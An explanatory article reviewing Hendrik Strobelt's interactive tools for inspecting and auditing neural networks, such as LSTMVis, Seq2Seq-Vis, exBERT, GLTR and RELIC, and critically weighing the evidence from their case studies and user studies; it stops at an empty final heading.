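# Hendrik Strobelt on interactive visualization as a way to understand and audit neural networks

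## What Strobelt argues, for whom, and within what limits

Interactive visualization of neural networks is an area of computer science research in which people build displays of a model's data, internal numbers or outputs that a user can select from, filter and change. The purpose is to find out what a network has learned and why it makes mistakes. It is part of the wider field of interpretability, where other researchers analyze networks mathematically or write programs that search them automatically.

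Hendrik Strobelt is a senior research scientist at IBM Research and the explainability lead of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. He studied computer science in Dresden, earned a doctorate in Konstanz for work on visualizing large document collections, and joined IBM in 2017 after posts in New York and at Harvard, according to Möbius (2026) in *Found his calling*.

Since 2016 Strobelt and a changing group of co-authors have argued that people understand a network better when they start with a hunch about what it does, look at its workings on screen, and then change something to test the hunch. This approach can fairly be called hypothesis-driven exploration. The last step is a what-if test, in which the user alters an input, an internal value or an output word and watches what happens to the result.

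### What a language model computes

Most of this work deals with language models, networks that read text and predict the next word. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, describe a kind in wide use at the time, the recurrent neural network, which reads one word after another. The network first converts word number t into a list of numbers, xₜ. It merges this list with another, hₜ₋₁, which carries over what it has kept from the earlier words, and so gets an updated list:

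hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Each number in hₜ is a hidden state. To make a prediction, the network multiplies the hidden states by a table of learned weights W, adds a learned list b, and passes the resulting scores through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

p(next word | words so far) = softmax(W hₜ + b)

The model gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary. Strobelt puts the number of candidates at roughly 50,000 per step in *Human interaction and collaboration with ML models*, the slides of an undated talk from about 2020. A further procedure then picks a word by taking the most likely one every time, drawing at random from the top few, or keeping several candidates open to see which leads to the most likely sentence (beam search).

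Later designs rely on attention, the weights that set how much each input word counts at a given step. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, each layer uses attention to update each word's list of numbers based on the words around it.

These numbers have no labels, because training sets them and nobody decides beforehand that hidden state 37 will track, say, open brackets. A network with 500 hidden states produces half a million values when it reads a 1,000-word article, not counting its millions of learned weights. Drawing these values in the obvious way is also misleading. An early prototype by Strobelt and colleagues showed the hidden states as a grid of colored cells, with one row per state. They abandoned it partly because such a grid encourages viewers to look for patterns among neighboring rows, even though the order of the rows is arbitrary.

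In the November 2018 VentureBeat article *IBM Harvard develop tool to tackle black box problem in AI translation*, Strobelt says that fixing older translation software was like using a phone book, because a developer could look up the rule behind an error and correct it. He says "you can't create such a book easily" for a network that learns the whole task from examples, and the team looked for a replacement.

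### Why a person should be looking

Strobelt and five co-authors make the argument most fully in *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Explaining (Large) NLP Models* (Brath, Keim and colleagues, 2023), a position paper. (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computing that deals with human language.) The six formed a working group at a May 2022 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting center for computer scientists. According to Collins, Fokkens and colleagues in *Visual Text Analytics*, eight of the 28 people there had their main background in linguistics, language processing or machine learning, and the rest were visualization experts. So the paper is largely a case that visualization specialists make for their own field, using examples and open questions rather than an experiment.

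Their central claim is that exploring the inside of a model with millions or billions of parameters is an open-ended task that "cannot be solved solely in an automated way". They reason that interactive displays suit problems that are hard to state mathematically, and that a person examining an unfamiliar model usually can't yet say what they are looking for. With a display, that person can notice something odd, investigate it and change course.

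The word "solely" matters because Brath and colleagues accept automation as a helper. In one of their examples, text classifiers find the toxic posts before a display shows how those posts are distributed. I think the weak point is elsewhere.

The 2023 argument is that a person must examine the network because nobody has written down the goal. This would not follow if a program could come up with its own hypotheses about a network and check them, a possibility the argument does not cover.

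Exploration usually gives the user a better question. Brath and colleagues write that analysts may come away with "more formal hypotheses that can be investigated later on". Strobelt's group had worked this way since 2016, when it listed three goals for LSTMVis, its display of hidden states: to form a hypothesis about what the states capture, to refine it, and to compare models and datasets. The group noted that refining a hypothesis can mean rejecting it. LMdiff, which Strobelt demonstrated at the Dagstuhl seminar, has a similar purpose. It shows the word probabilities of two language models side by side so that a user can find passages where they differ and guess why.

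This makes the claim modest. If a display yields hypotheses, a striking picture proves nothing by itself, and the method's value depends on how many of those hypotheses hold up under later testing.

### Jane, Jim and the difference between auditing and debugging

The 2023 paper's clearest example concerns bias. A display that Adam Pearce published in 2021 shows which occupations a language model rates most probable after "Jane worked as a" and "Jim worked as a". The top predictions are waitress, teacher and nurse for Jane, and mechanic, carpenter and salesman for Jim. Only the name has changed, so it must account for the difference. Brath and colleagues also include a display of attention in BERT, an older language model from Google. When BERT links a pronoun to a person, "nurse" is among the words with the most weight for "she", and "doctor" is among those for "he".

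This is auditing, the search for faults that nobody has yet identified. Debugging starts from a known error, such as a mistranslated sentence, and traces its cause. Seq2Seq-Vis, the tool Strobelt was describing with the phone book, does this for translation models. Someone debugging can check whether the error is gone, but an auditor has no known error to start from or check against, and may not even know which names to try.

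In this example, the display is useful at the start, when a person sees two lists of jobs side by side and realizes that there is something to measure. Comparing one pair of names doesn't show how large the bias is, or whether it does harm in a product built on the model. Once somebody has thought of swapping names, a short script can run hundreds of names and occupations and report the average gap without a visualization.

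### Different users, different views

Strobelt and colleagues identified three user roles after meeting with a language processing group and a computational biology group. Architects design new kinds of network and want to compare variants. Trainers, such as bioinformaticians, take a known design and train it on data from a field they know well. End users apply a finished model and want to explain its results or find out what went wrong. Strobelt's team built LSTMVis for architects, added trainers after feedback on the first prototype, and left end users for later. In 2018 Strobelt told VentureBeat that Seq2Seq-Vis was also for architects and trainers.

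By 2023 there were four groups, which Brath and colleagues sorted by how much they know about models and about the data. Model architects know a lot about models and perhaps little about the subject matter, and the opposite is true of domain experts. Data scientists fall in the middle, and general users may know little about either. Their needs differ accordingly. A model builder looking for bugs may want fine detail about structure and parameters. A domain expert wants to see how the model encodes the field's concepts. A general user may want to know whether the model is biased and what in the training data caused the bias.

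The 2023 list no longer has a separate role for the trainer. Its domain expert may well treat the network as a black box, whereas the domain expert of 2016 trained it. This fits a period when more people were adapting large ready-made models than training their own. The least expert group has changed too. The end users of 2016 were still professionals, either data scientists or product engineers, but a general user in 2023 could be anyone typing a sentence into Google Translate. These users are the least likely to notice that a picture is misleading, and most of the paper's displays, such as attention graphs and maps of internal representations, would mean little to them. Neither list is based on a survey. Both are sets of working categories, useful mainly as a reminder to ask whom a tool is for.

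### Models built for inspection

Strobelt summarizes his program in his talk slides as "observe interact collaborate". He suggests that physicists build models of nature and that a neural network is already such a model, so a person trying to understand one is building a model of a model. He then draws a lesson from each of three projects. GANPaint lets a user edit a generated photograph through the network's own units for things like trees and doors, and Strobelt concludes from it that interactive tools can help people create things with a model and build intuition about it. His lesson from GLTR, a detector of machine-written text, is not to be afraid of building a tool, since "maybe someone else finds a solution". The third project, on chemical reactions, leads him to suggest that a network can serve as a complex statistical instrument for finding hidden regularities, and that visualization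 can help people read it.

In *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference*, Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues (2019) present a design theory that distinguishes three ways a user can engage with a model. In passive observation, the user sees a fixed picture. In interactive observation, the user can change inputs or call up internal values, and the model responds. In interactive collaboration, the user can also intervene in the model's intermediate choices, which requires building the model differently from the start.

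The extra part is a "hook", a variable inside the model that stands for a choice a person can understand. The paper's comparison is with a railway. An observer may be able to predict where a train will end up and still not know which of two tracks it will take; a visible lever settles the matter. Mathematically the hook is a variable z, and the model sums over its possible values:

p(next word) = Σ p(next word | z) × p(z)

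Every term also depends on the input document and the words written so far. One network computes p(z), the probability of each setting of the lever, and another predicts the next word given that setting.

Gehrmann and colleagues built this into a program that summarizes articles. Each word of the source gets a tag, and the model may copy only words tagged 1. When the user deselects a sentence, the program blocks copying from it. Given a summary, including one the user has edited, the program also highlights the parts of the source that the summary covers. In their example, an invented user called Anna summarizes a news story about water on Mars. She asks for three sentences, deletes a later one she dislikes, rules out the passage it came from and asks again. When she types "the water is", the model continues with "very likely wet for a longer period of time", and Anna corrects only the tense.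 Summarizers were weak in 2019, and the example illustrates what the interface allows but doesn't test how real writers would fare with it.

The highlights that run backward from summary to source come from a network independent of the one that writes the summary. They estimate what the summary drew on, but can't show how the writing model arrived at it. The first version scored well on accuracy but gave users no useful information, so the team trained a better one until its output matched human intuition. Matching intuition is a sensible goal for an interface, but it is weaker evidence about the writing model's reasoning, since an explanation can match intuition and still be wrong. The forward hook doesn't have this problem, because blocking a word does make it unavailable for copying.

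Each hook makes training harder, may lower performance and gives the user more to handle, so the summarizer has only one, though in this case the hook also improved fully automatic summaries. Brath and colleagues returned to the idea in 2023, calling for architectures that are easier to debug and explore and still perform competitively. They hold that being able to understand a model is valuable in itself and that benchmark scores don't measure this value.

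### Where the authors draw the line

Brath and co-authors acknowledge that visualizations "rarely play a role in confirming formal hypotheses quantitatively", and that an automatic method or plain highlighting does better for a well-defined goal such as text search. Network diagrams work for a few nodes but are hard to extend to whole structures, and the size of large models strains every technique they list. Together with the central claim, these limits suggest that visualization becomes less useful as questions become more precise.

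Gehrmann and colleagues rule out collaborative models for processing massive data, because these models need a person to oversee them and intervene. They also see no benefit in using them where the person and the model produce nothing together, as when a phone recognizes its owner's face. They warn that a collaborative interface could steer users toward whatever the model has learned, and that measuring speed and accuracy would not reveal this.

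In the 2021 manifesto *The Role of Interactive Visualization in Fostering Trust in AI*, Beauxis-Aussalet, Behrisch, Strobelt and thirteen co-authors argue that trust is not a technical problem and that it shifts over time, so people have to keep reconsidering it. Someone may trust a system because a friend recommended it, and no display of how the system works affects that. They still call visualization crucial for human agency, as the interface between people, data and algorithms. But they want tools that help users decide how far to trust a system, rather than tools that make them trust it more. They also admit that their field lacks a workable theory of whether people can come to trust a system at all, or only the people who made it.

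They warn most strongly that a display can favor one interpretation, by accident or by design, and that a display explaining only part of a model, or only single decisions, may feed confirmation bias or create unjustified trust. The risk is especially high when a method starts from a hunch. Someone who suspects gender bias will type in the names Jane and Jim and probably find it, but someone who suspects nothing may see no reason to worry about the same model.

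## Case studies by the tools' makers: finding patterns and tracing errors

Users of LSTMVis, the 2016 display of hidden states, must start with a hunch by picking a phrase that seems to have some interesting property. The program then searches a large text for other passages that put the network in a similar state. If those passages share the property, the hunch gains some support.

### How LSTMVis finds matches

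The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold ℓ. A hidden state is "on" at a word if its value there is at least ℓ, and the program keeps the states that stay on through the whole phrase. The user can also require a state to be off at the word just before or after the phrase, which removes states that are on most of the time.

Strobelt and colleagues call the remaining set S₁. For any other passage, running from word a to word b, the program forms the set

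S₂ = {c : hₜ,c ≥ ℓ for every word t from a to b}

where hₜ,c is the value of hidden state c at word t. It ranks passages by the number of states they share with the selection, |S₁ ∩ S₂|. When two passages tie, the one with fewer extra states comes first, and after that the program looks at length. The top 50 passages appear on screen, one per row, and the user can color their words by part of speech or any other label that comes with the data.

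Here is a small invented example, in which the user's phrase has left hidden states 2, 5 and 6 selected:

| Passage | States that stay on | Shared | Extra | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {2, 5, 6} | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| B | {1, 2, 5, 6} | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | {2, 5} | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Passage C has no extra states but still comes last, because the ranking sorts first by the number of shared states. A passage with all three selected states on, plus two hundred others, would rank above it. A high rank therefore doesn't mean that the network was in nearly the same condition in both places. The ranking also ignores how far each value is above the threshold.

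The team had tried starting from an overview of all the hidden states and zooming in, but found that this did little to reveal patterns they could interpret in large datasets. They also tested programs that filter the states automatically, and dropped them because the results were harder to relate to the text. Their experience gives some support for starting from a hunch instead, though this evidence rests on the designers' own impressions.

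### Brackets, phrases and DNA

In the first LSTMVis case study, the team trained a network on an artificial language of brackets and digits, in which brackets nest up to four levels deep and each digit gives the current depth. They suspected that the network's hidden states track depth. When they selected an opening bracket followed by a 4, they saw several states activate at the fourth level. The tool matched this selection to other fourth-level passages of varying length. Earlier researchers had already shown that such networks can count brackets, so this case tests the display more than the network.

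The team trained a network with 650 hidden states to predict the next word in ordinary English, using the Penn Treebank, a collection of texts that linguists have labeled for grammar. When they selected "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, though they began with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases. The network seemed to have learned to distinguish the two without any training in grammar.

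Strobelt and colleagues concede that the tool "cannot confirm or deny" a hypothesis like this, so they checked it outside the tool. They computed the set S₁ for every noun and verb phrase in a labeled part of the treebank, then plotted each set as a point using principal component analysis, which reduces data with many dimensions to a few. Noun phrases and verb phrases fell into different regions of the plot.

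This plot is much better evidence than the matches because it covers every labeled phrase, not just two hand-picked ones, but it doesn't include an error rate. The two types of phrase also consist of different sorts of words, so states that merely track whether the current word is an adjective or a verb might produce the same two clusters. The team didn't switch any of these states off to see whether the predictions got worse, so the network may encode the distinction without using it.

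The third case came from a genomics researcher who contacted the team after the tool's release, with a network that predicts where proteins bind to DNA. The network was trained on a sequence of 2.3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. Using LSTMVis, the researcher noticed that one layer used very few of its states and that another showed artifacts from a badly aligned layer. The team calls this debugging, but it is closer to auditing, since nobody seems to have been looking for either fault. The observations informed the design of later experiments, but the team doesn't report whether fixing the faults made the predictions more accurate.

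### The missing word "dunkel"

*Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes a more typical debugging case. A German-to-English model is given the sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird", which means that the longest journeys begin when it gets dark in the streets. Its translation ends "when it gets to the streets", omitting "dunkel" (dark).

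The model works in five stages, and any of them could be to blame. The authors tell the story through a trainer who checks them in turn:

- **Encoder.** This stage turns the German words into lists of numbers. The trainer looks up the twenty most similar lists from the training data, and most of them come from variations of "dunkel". The model seems to have read the word correctly.
- **Decoder.** This stage tracks the English sentence so far. Similar points in the training data continue with "dark", "darker" or "darkness", so it looks sound too.
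- **Attention.** A thick line connects the position after "gets" to "dunkel", which means that the German word has a high weight there.
- **Prediction.** The model rates "to" slightly more probable than "dark". The trainer lets this pass, because the search should make up for a narrow local mistake.
- **Search.** Beam search keeps only the K most probable partial sentences at each step. The tree on screen shows that none of them contained "dark".

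The search is therefore the most likely cause of the error. When the trainer clicks on "dark" in the list of predictions, forcing the model to use that word, the model completes the sentence correctly.

This what-if test shows that the model can finish the sentence once it has the right word, "dark". Strobelt and colleagues write that a wider search, with a larger K, would "probably" have considered "dark", but the test doesn't show this and they report no run with a larger K.

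Even a search that considered "dark" might have rejected it. In its simplest form, beam search multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a sentence and returns the sentence with the highest product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "to" has a probability of 0.42 and "dark" 0.40. If the rest of the sentence has a probability of 0.3 after "to" and 0.5 after "dark", the products are 0.126 and 0.200. The search then returns the correct sentence unless it is too narrow to keep "dark", so a narrow search is at fault for the error. But if the rest has a probability of 0.5 after "to" and 0.4 after "dark", the products are 0.210 and 0.160. Widening the search would not correct the error in this case, because the fault lies in the predictions.

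Forcing the word would give the same corrected sentence in both situations. The paper states that "dark" leads to a more likely sentence overall, but the case study doesn't compare the two totals. Comparing them, or rerunning the sentence with a larger K, would have settled the question in a few minutes. The display had narrowed the problem enough to make such a test obvious.

In another example, an undertrained model writes "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart". The display shows the decoder returning to nearly the same internal position after each repetition, but it doesn't show why. The user can break the loop by forcing a different word, though the paper leaves open how to prevent such loops in general.

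### From exBERT to a chemistry algorithm

By 2019 transformers were replacing the networks that these two tools were built around. A transformer layer runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads. Each head converts the list of numbers for word i into a query qᵢ, and the lists for all the words into a table of keys K, with d numbers per key. It then computes the attention weights for word i:

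Aᵢ = softmax(qᵢKᵀ / √d)

A display can draw these weights as lines of varying thickness from one word to all the others.

In *exBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) combine this drawing with a search like the one in LSTMVis. In their main example, they hide the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and trace its position through BERT's 12 layers. At each layer, the program finds the 50 words in *The Wizard of Oz* whose internal representations are most similar to the one at that position. In the early layers, the matches are mostly punctuation and words like "the". By layer 6 they are mostly verbs, and BERT's final predictions for the hidden word include "see", "hear" and "breathe". In another example, one attention head points to the next word in all 50 matches.

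Some of Hoover and colleagues' findings are less well supported. They looked for heads in layer 5 that detect the direct object of a verb. No single head did, and a first combination of six detected something else. After more exploring, they settled on a pair that detects direct objects but does not reliably distinguish them from another relation. A layer with 12 heads has 4,095 possible combinations, so a patient user with one sentence and one novel will probably find one that fits. They present the result as exploratory, and it needs to be tested on new sentences.

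A discovery in chemistry did later undergo such a test. Chemists often need to know which atom in the starting materials becomes which atom in the product, and they had spent years writing rules for this task, called atom-mapping. Strobelt and Hoover joined a group that had trained a small transformer on 2.8 million reactions written as text. The group hid parts of each reaction and had the model fill them in. The training data contained no atom maps.

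While viewing attention patterns on screen, the group noticed that some heads connected atoms in the product to the matching atoms in the starting materials. In *Unsupervised Attention-Guided Atom-Mapping*, Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues (2020) single out head 6 in layer 11 and cite exBERT among the interactive tools for this kind of work. Strobelt links exBERT to the discovery more directly in his talk slides, with an arrow from exBERT to RXNMapper, the resulting program.

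RXNMapper finds the atom in the product and the atom in the starting materials that have the strongest attention between them, and maps one to the other. It then multiplies the attention between their neighbors by 90, since atoms that are adjacent before a reaction usually stay adjacent, and repeats the process until it has mapped every atom. It never pairs atoms of different elements.

Schwaller, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Extraction of organic chemistry grammar from unsupervised learning of chemical reactions*, compared RXNMapper's maps with reference maps for 49,000 patent reactions. The maps matched in 96.8% of cases. The researchers checked the 1,551 mismatches by hand and judged RXNMapper's map to be wrong in 284, chemically equivalent to the reference in 415 and better in 436. The remaining 416 reactions were questionable or lacked key ingredients. Excluding those gives the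 paper's headline figure of 99.4% correct.

The 96.8% is the safer figure. The group itself judged the disagreements between its program and the reference, and it checked only those, so a mistake shared by both maps would count as correct. The group also used some labels, choosing the model, layer and head by their scores on 996 reactions with known maps, although the paper calls the method completely unsupervised.

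Those labels turned out to be a weak point. Grandjean, Raffaud and colleagues (2026), in *RXNMapper-v2*, whose team includes two of the original authors, found that the dataset behind them contained faulty and ambiguous maps. They retrained the model, chose the head again using 4,533 better-checked reactions, and compared both versions with LocalMapper, a competing program:

| Benchmark | Reactions | Original RXNMapper | RXNMapper-v2 | LocalMapper |
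|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden dataset | 1,758 | 86.42% | 89.12% | 89.02% |
| Pistachio | 13,862 | 85.10% | 87.25% | 80.59% |
| AstraZeneca | 103,286 | 96.79% | 97.34% | 94.13% |

The Pistachio test draws at most a few reactions from each of more than two thousand classes, so rare reactions have far more weight than they did in 2021. Reactions that rearrange a molecule's carbon skeleton are still hard for all the programs, but the pattern that people first noticed on a screen holds across more than 100,000 reactions.

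Grandjean and colleagues chose their head by scoring every head in the last three layers at 150 stages of training, a total of 3,600 combinations, rather than by eye. As with Jane and Jim, people got the idea from the display, and a program could then do the searching.

### Whether attention explains an output

In February 2019, before exBERT appeared, *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) challenged the practice of reading attention weights as reasons. Jain and Wallace found that the weights often don't correlate with other measures of each word's importance, such as how sensitive the output is to a small change in the input. They could also find very different sets of weights that led to practically the same prediction. If a model gives the same answer whether it attends to "terrible" or to "the", a thick line to "terrible" doesn't explain the answer.

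Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion that year by setting the highest attention weight to zero. The prediction often stayed the same, according to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), although words with the highest weights generally influenced it more than those with the lowest.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what one means by an explanation. A set of weights can be one valid account of a prediction without being the only one. They also objected that changing the weights alone ignores the rest of the model, which learned together with them. They proposed four tests. One compares the model with a version that gives all words equal weight, and another trains a model to reach the same predictions with different attention. Such alternative weights did exist, but they did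 poorly when reused in a simpler diagnostic model, so the original weights seemed to carry some information that the substitutes lacked. On some datasets, though, equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so attention can't explain much there.

The debate is unresolved, and *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) reports no definitive theoretical support for either position. Most early experiments used simple text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, so their results don't transfer directly to transformers with many heads and layers. A common compromise is to treat attention as a clue and then test it. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, the researchers delete the highest-attention sentences from a legal case and check whether the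 model's prediction changes.

Jain and Wallace's objection affects some of Strobelt's cases more than others. In the "dunkel" story, the trainer ruled out the attention stage as the source of the error because of a thick line, which is the inference they question. Seq2Seq-Vis lets users overwrite the attention weights and translate again, which would have been a stronger check. The BERT display that links "she" to "nurse" has the same weakness. RXNMapper is largely unaffected because it uses attention to predict atom maps, and the predictions are scored. This use doesn't require the weights to explain why the model filled a gap as it did.

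Hoover and colleagues knew about the dispute and warn that relying on attention alone can lead to faulty interpretations. This is one reason exBERT also searches for words with similar internal representations.

### When matching examples mislead

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that gave individual neurons, meaning single numbers in a layer's output, their highest values. A neuron's sentences often had an obvious theme in one dataset but a different theme in another, so results from one dataset could misleadingly suggest that the neuron stood for a single theme. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023).

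The top matches can only come from the text someone chose to search. In a hypothetical case, a neuron that tracks something complicated may seem to track song titles in one collection and dates in another, with each list of matches convincing by itself.

LSTMVis and exBERT both work this way, showing the top 50 matches from one collection at a time. The noun phrase finding and the check outside the tool both come from the Penn Treebank, and the main exBERT examples all come from one novel. LSTMVis has some protection against the illusion because it usually matches on a group of states. Its makers had noticed that single states rarely had a clear meaning in text, apart from a few for quotes, brackets and commas. But nobody has shown that using groups of states avoids the problem.

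Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets, which both tools allow because users can load their own texts. Searching can therefore still be worthwhile, although the illusion is a reason to distrust any single search.

Later work treats the illusion as a known hazard. The 2023 survey notes that BERT has some directions, or combinations of neurons, whose meaning holds across datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next word, using examples from at least two parts of a varied collection. The researchers argue that this makes the illusion less likely, but concede that it could still occur.

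### What hand-picked cases leave out

The LSTMVis team trained and explored many networks, including translators, summarizers and classifiers, and wrote up a handful of examples. They don't say how many of their hunches failed, so readers can't tell from the published cases how often a hunch worked out.

These case studies show that a person using LSTMVis can recover a pattern already known to be there, and that a person using Seq2Seq-Vis can trace a bad translation to a specific suspected cause. They don't show how often this happens, or whether someone who didn't build the tool could do it. They also don't compare the tools with simpler methods, such as printing the model's top ten predictions at each step.

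This problem affects RXNMapper less, because the accuracy of the atom maps doesn't depend on how anyone came across them, and other researchers can measure it again. Still, RXNMapper's makers may well have picked it as their best story, and it is little evidence of how often browsing through attention patterns leads to a useful discovery.

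## What happened when other people used such tools

The best measurement of whether one of Strobelt's displays helps its users comes from GLTR, a detector of machine-written text. Most studies of these tools ask people what they thought of them, but Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) counted how many correct answers 35 students gave on a task, first without the display and then with it.

### How GLTR colors a text

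GLTR runs a text through a language model. For each word, the model ranks its whole vocabulary by how likely each entry is to come next, and GLTR looks up the rank of the word that actually appears. GLTR colors that word green if it ranks in the top 10, yellow if in the top 100, red if in the top 1,000, and purple if lower. The public version used BERT or a small version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

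Machine-written text of that time showed little red or purple, because developers made their programs favor likely words to keep the writing fluent. One method allows only the model's 40 most likely words at each step. Another, called temperature, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.7, a word that was 100 times as probable as another becomes about 720 times as probable. Human writers have no such restriction. When GPT-2 was used to rank the words, those outside its top 100 appeared 2.41 times as often in human texts as in generated ones.

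GLTR also charts the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p(w) log p(w), which is low when the model gives one word nearly all the probability. People sometimes write an unlikely word even when the entropy is low, but this was rare in generated text.

### The student experiment

The students were volunteers from a university course on language processing. They judged five texts without colors, received a short tutorial, and then judged five more with colors, under a 90-second limit. Each set contained two passages from GPT-2, one from Heliograf (the *Washington Post*'s program for reporting local sports and elections) and two from the *New York Times*. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. The researchers randomized which texts appeared in which round, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to easier texts in the second round.

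The order of the rounds is a bigger problem. The colored round always came second, after practice and a tutorial that showed a colored human passage and a colored generated one. The paper says the students improved "without any prior training", which is hard to reconcile with that tutorial. A second group that had practiced and then judged plain text again would have shown how much of the gain came from the colors.

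Three of every five texts were fake, so a student who answered "fake" every time would have scored 60%, better than the class did in the first round. The tutorial could therefore have produced up to 5.8 points of the 18.1-point gain just by making students suspicious of every text. To gain the other 12.3 points, they had to tell real texts from fake ones.

The first-round figures also don't fit together. According to the paper, the students believed 56.0% of the texts overall, 51.4% of the GPT-2 passages and 68.6% of the Heliograf ones. If all 35 students judged all five texts, they believed 38 of the 70 *New York Times* passages and gave 83 correct answers out of 175, or 47.4%. Missing answers or a reporting error might explain the gap. The students did better in the colored round on either figure, but the size of the gain is less certain.

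The students also noticed patterns that the colors don't encode. GPT-2 kept repeating the name Pérez where a person would have written "he", and Heliograf wrote one sentence after another with the same structure. As with RXNMapper, people looking at a display noticed patterns that a program could then count.

### The same colors without a person

Gehrmann and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the color counts. They took 50 texts from each of six sources, three human and three generated, and used four sources for training and the other two for testing. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.63 for one that used only the words in each text. AUC is the chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen generated text as more likely to be generated than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would give 0.5.

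The classifier's AUC of 0.87 and the students' accuracy of 72.3% measure different things, so they don't show whether the classifier did better than the students. A student had to commit to an answer for every text, and the resulting accuracy depends on how many of the texts are fake. AUC compares pairs of texts, so it needs no cutoff and doesn't depend on the proportion of fakes. The classifier's texts were also different and included children's books and scientific abstracts. A fair comparison would run the classifier on the students' texts with a cutoff fixed in advance. That would also show whether a person adds anything once a program has counted the colors, which the study leaves open.

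All of these figures describe text from 2019 and shouldn't be applied to the models of 2026. Gehrmann and colleagues pointed out that text written in response to a hidden prompt has different statistics, because the detector lacks the prompt that made the words likely. This was a side issue for GPT-2 but is the normal case for chatbots, whose prompts the reader almost never sees. They also expected that forcing a program to choose rare words would make its writing less coherent. Current models can write coherently in an unusual style on request, so this obstacle to evading detection is weaker than it was. Developers also now train models further after next-word prediction, which moves their word choices away from the web text that GPT-2 learned to predict.

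### From words to claims

Strobelt's later co-authored studies test tools that mostly work with a model's inputs and outputs. For *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2023) first watched five people check facts in text from GPT-3. Four of them looked at word probabilities, which GLTR also displays, and agreed that these weren't enough to judge whether the model was confident in a statement. For example, a model may give "footballer" a low probability only because "football player" would fit just as well.

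RELIC has the model answer the same prompt many times. It splits one answer into separate claims and shows how many of the other answers support or contradict each. Ten people used it to correct a generated biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. When the model's answers disagreed on a detail, some of them made the text vaguer, for example by changing "2007" to "2000s". On average, they rated the tool's ease of use 5.70 out of 7, but their own confidence while using it 4.60. The study had no comparison group and didn't score the corrected biographies for accuracy.

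One participant "felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue", which happens when the model's other answers support a claim. This is reassuring only if consistent answers are more likely to be true, and a model can repeat the same mistake twenty times. The RELIC team acknowledges this, and three participants asked for evidence from outside the model.

Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues built LLM Analyzer, a tool for what-if tests on a prompt (*Interactive Analysis of LLMs using Meaningful Counterfactuals*, 2024). It removes or replaces phrases while keeping the sentences grammatical, and lists the model's answer to each version in a table. In the revised version of their study, eight people spent up to 20 minutes on one question that GPT-3.5 had answered. They rated the tool 4.62 out of 5 for exploring what-if scenarios and 3.50 for confidence.

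How the participants used the tool is more informative than the ratings. Five of the eight guessed which information the model needed and filtered the table to check. One found that deleting two seemingly irrelevant phrases made the answer wrong. So people who didn't build the tool do work in the way Strobelt describes, at least after its makers have demonstrated it and set the questions. Seven of the eight already knew other explanation methods, and the researchers say they have not yet tested the tool on real debugging or decisions.

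### A dermatologist looks at a classifier

Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, tried to reduce the cherry-picking that comes with inspecting one example at a time. Their method starts from saliency, a score for how much each part of an input mattered to the model's output. If S is the set of pixels with high saliency and G is the set that a person has marked as relevant, the agreement between them is

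|G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

which is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. Sorting images by this and two related scores takes the user straight to cases where the model was right for an odd reason.

A dermatologist spent 30 minutes using the method on a skin cancer classifier. After seeing how many images the model had classified based on the surrounding skin or artifacts in the photograph, the dermatologist said, "I would discard the model." Someone looking at a few random images might have missed how common the problem was.

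The session also showed how much the interpretation depends on the viewer. In other images the model relied on the lesion and the skin around it, and the dermatologist wondered whether it was detecting "subtle changes" that doctors miss. Reliance on skin outside the lesion was thus treated as a possible insight in one group of images and as a fault in another. Either reading could be right, since cancerous cells can spread beyond the visible lesion. Covering the skin and rerunning the model would have helped to decide between them, but the participants relied on looking at the images and discussing them.

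Boggust and colleagues also worked for 45 minutes with a researcher who had helped develop a saliency method. The researcher found wrongly annotated beer reviews that had gone unnoticed in the original analysis. The experiences of two people show that such discoveries are possible, but are too few to show how often they happen.

### When users prefer the interactive version

Lee, Hoover and colleagues (2023), again including Strobelt, ran a larger study of *Diffusion Explainer*, a tool that teaches beginners how the image generator Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a picture. Fifty-six non-experts both used the tool and read a popular blog post on the subject. Half started with the tool and half with the post, a precaution that the GLTR experiment lacked.

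Forty-four of the 56 participants preferred the tool to the post. Their ratings of the two differed most for settings that users could change and watch. For the guidance scale, which controls how closely the image follows the prompt, the tool scored 4.29 out of 5 for effectiveness and the post scored 2.91.

These are still opinions about learning. The study included a quiz, with questions such as which guidance values the tool supports, but only to exclude people who hadn't paid attention. The blog post went into technical detail that the tool left out on purpose, so participants may have liked the interaction, the simpler content or both.

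### Whether control improves understanding

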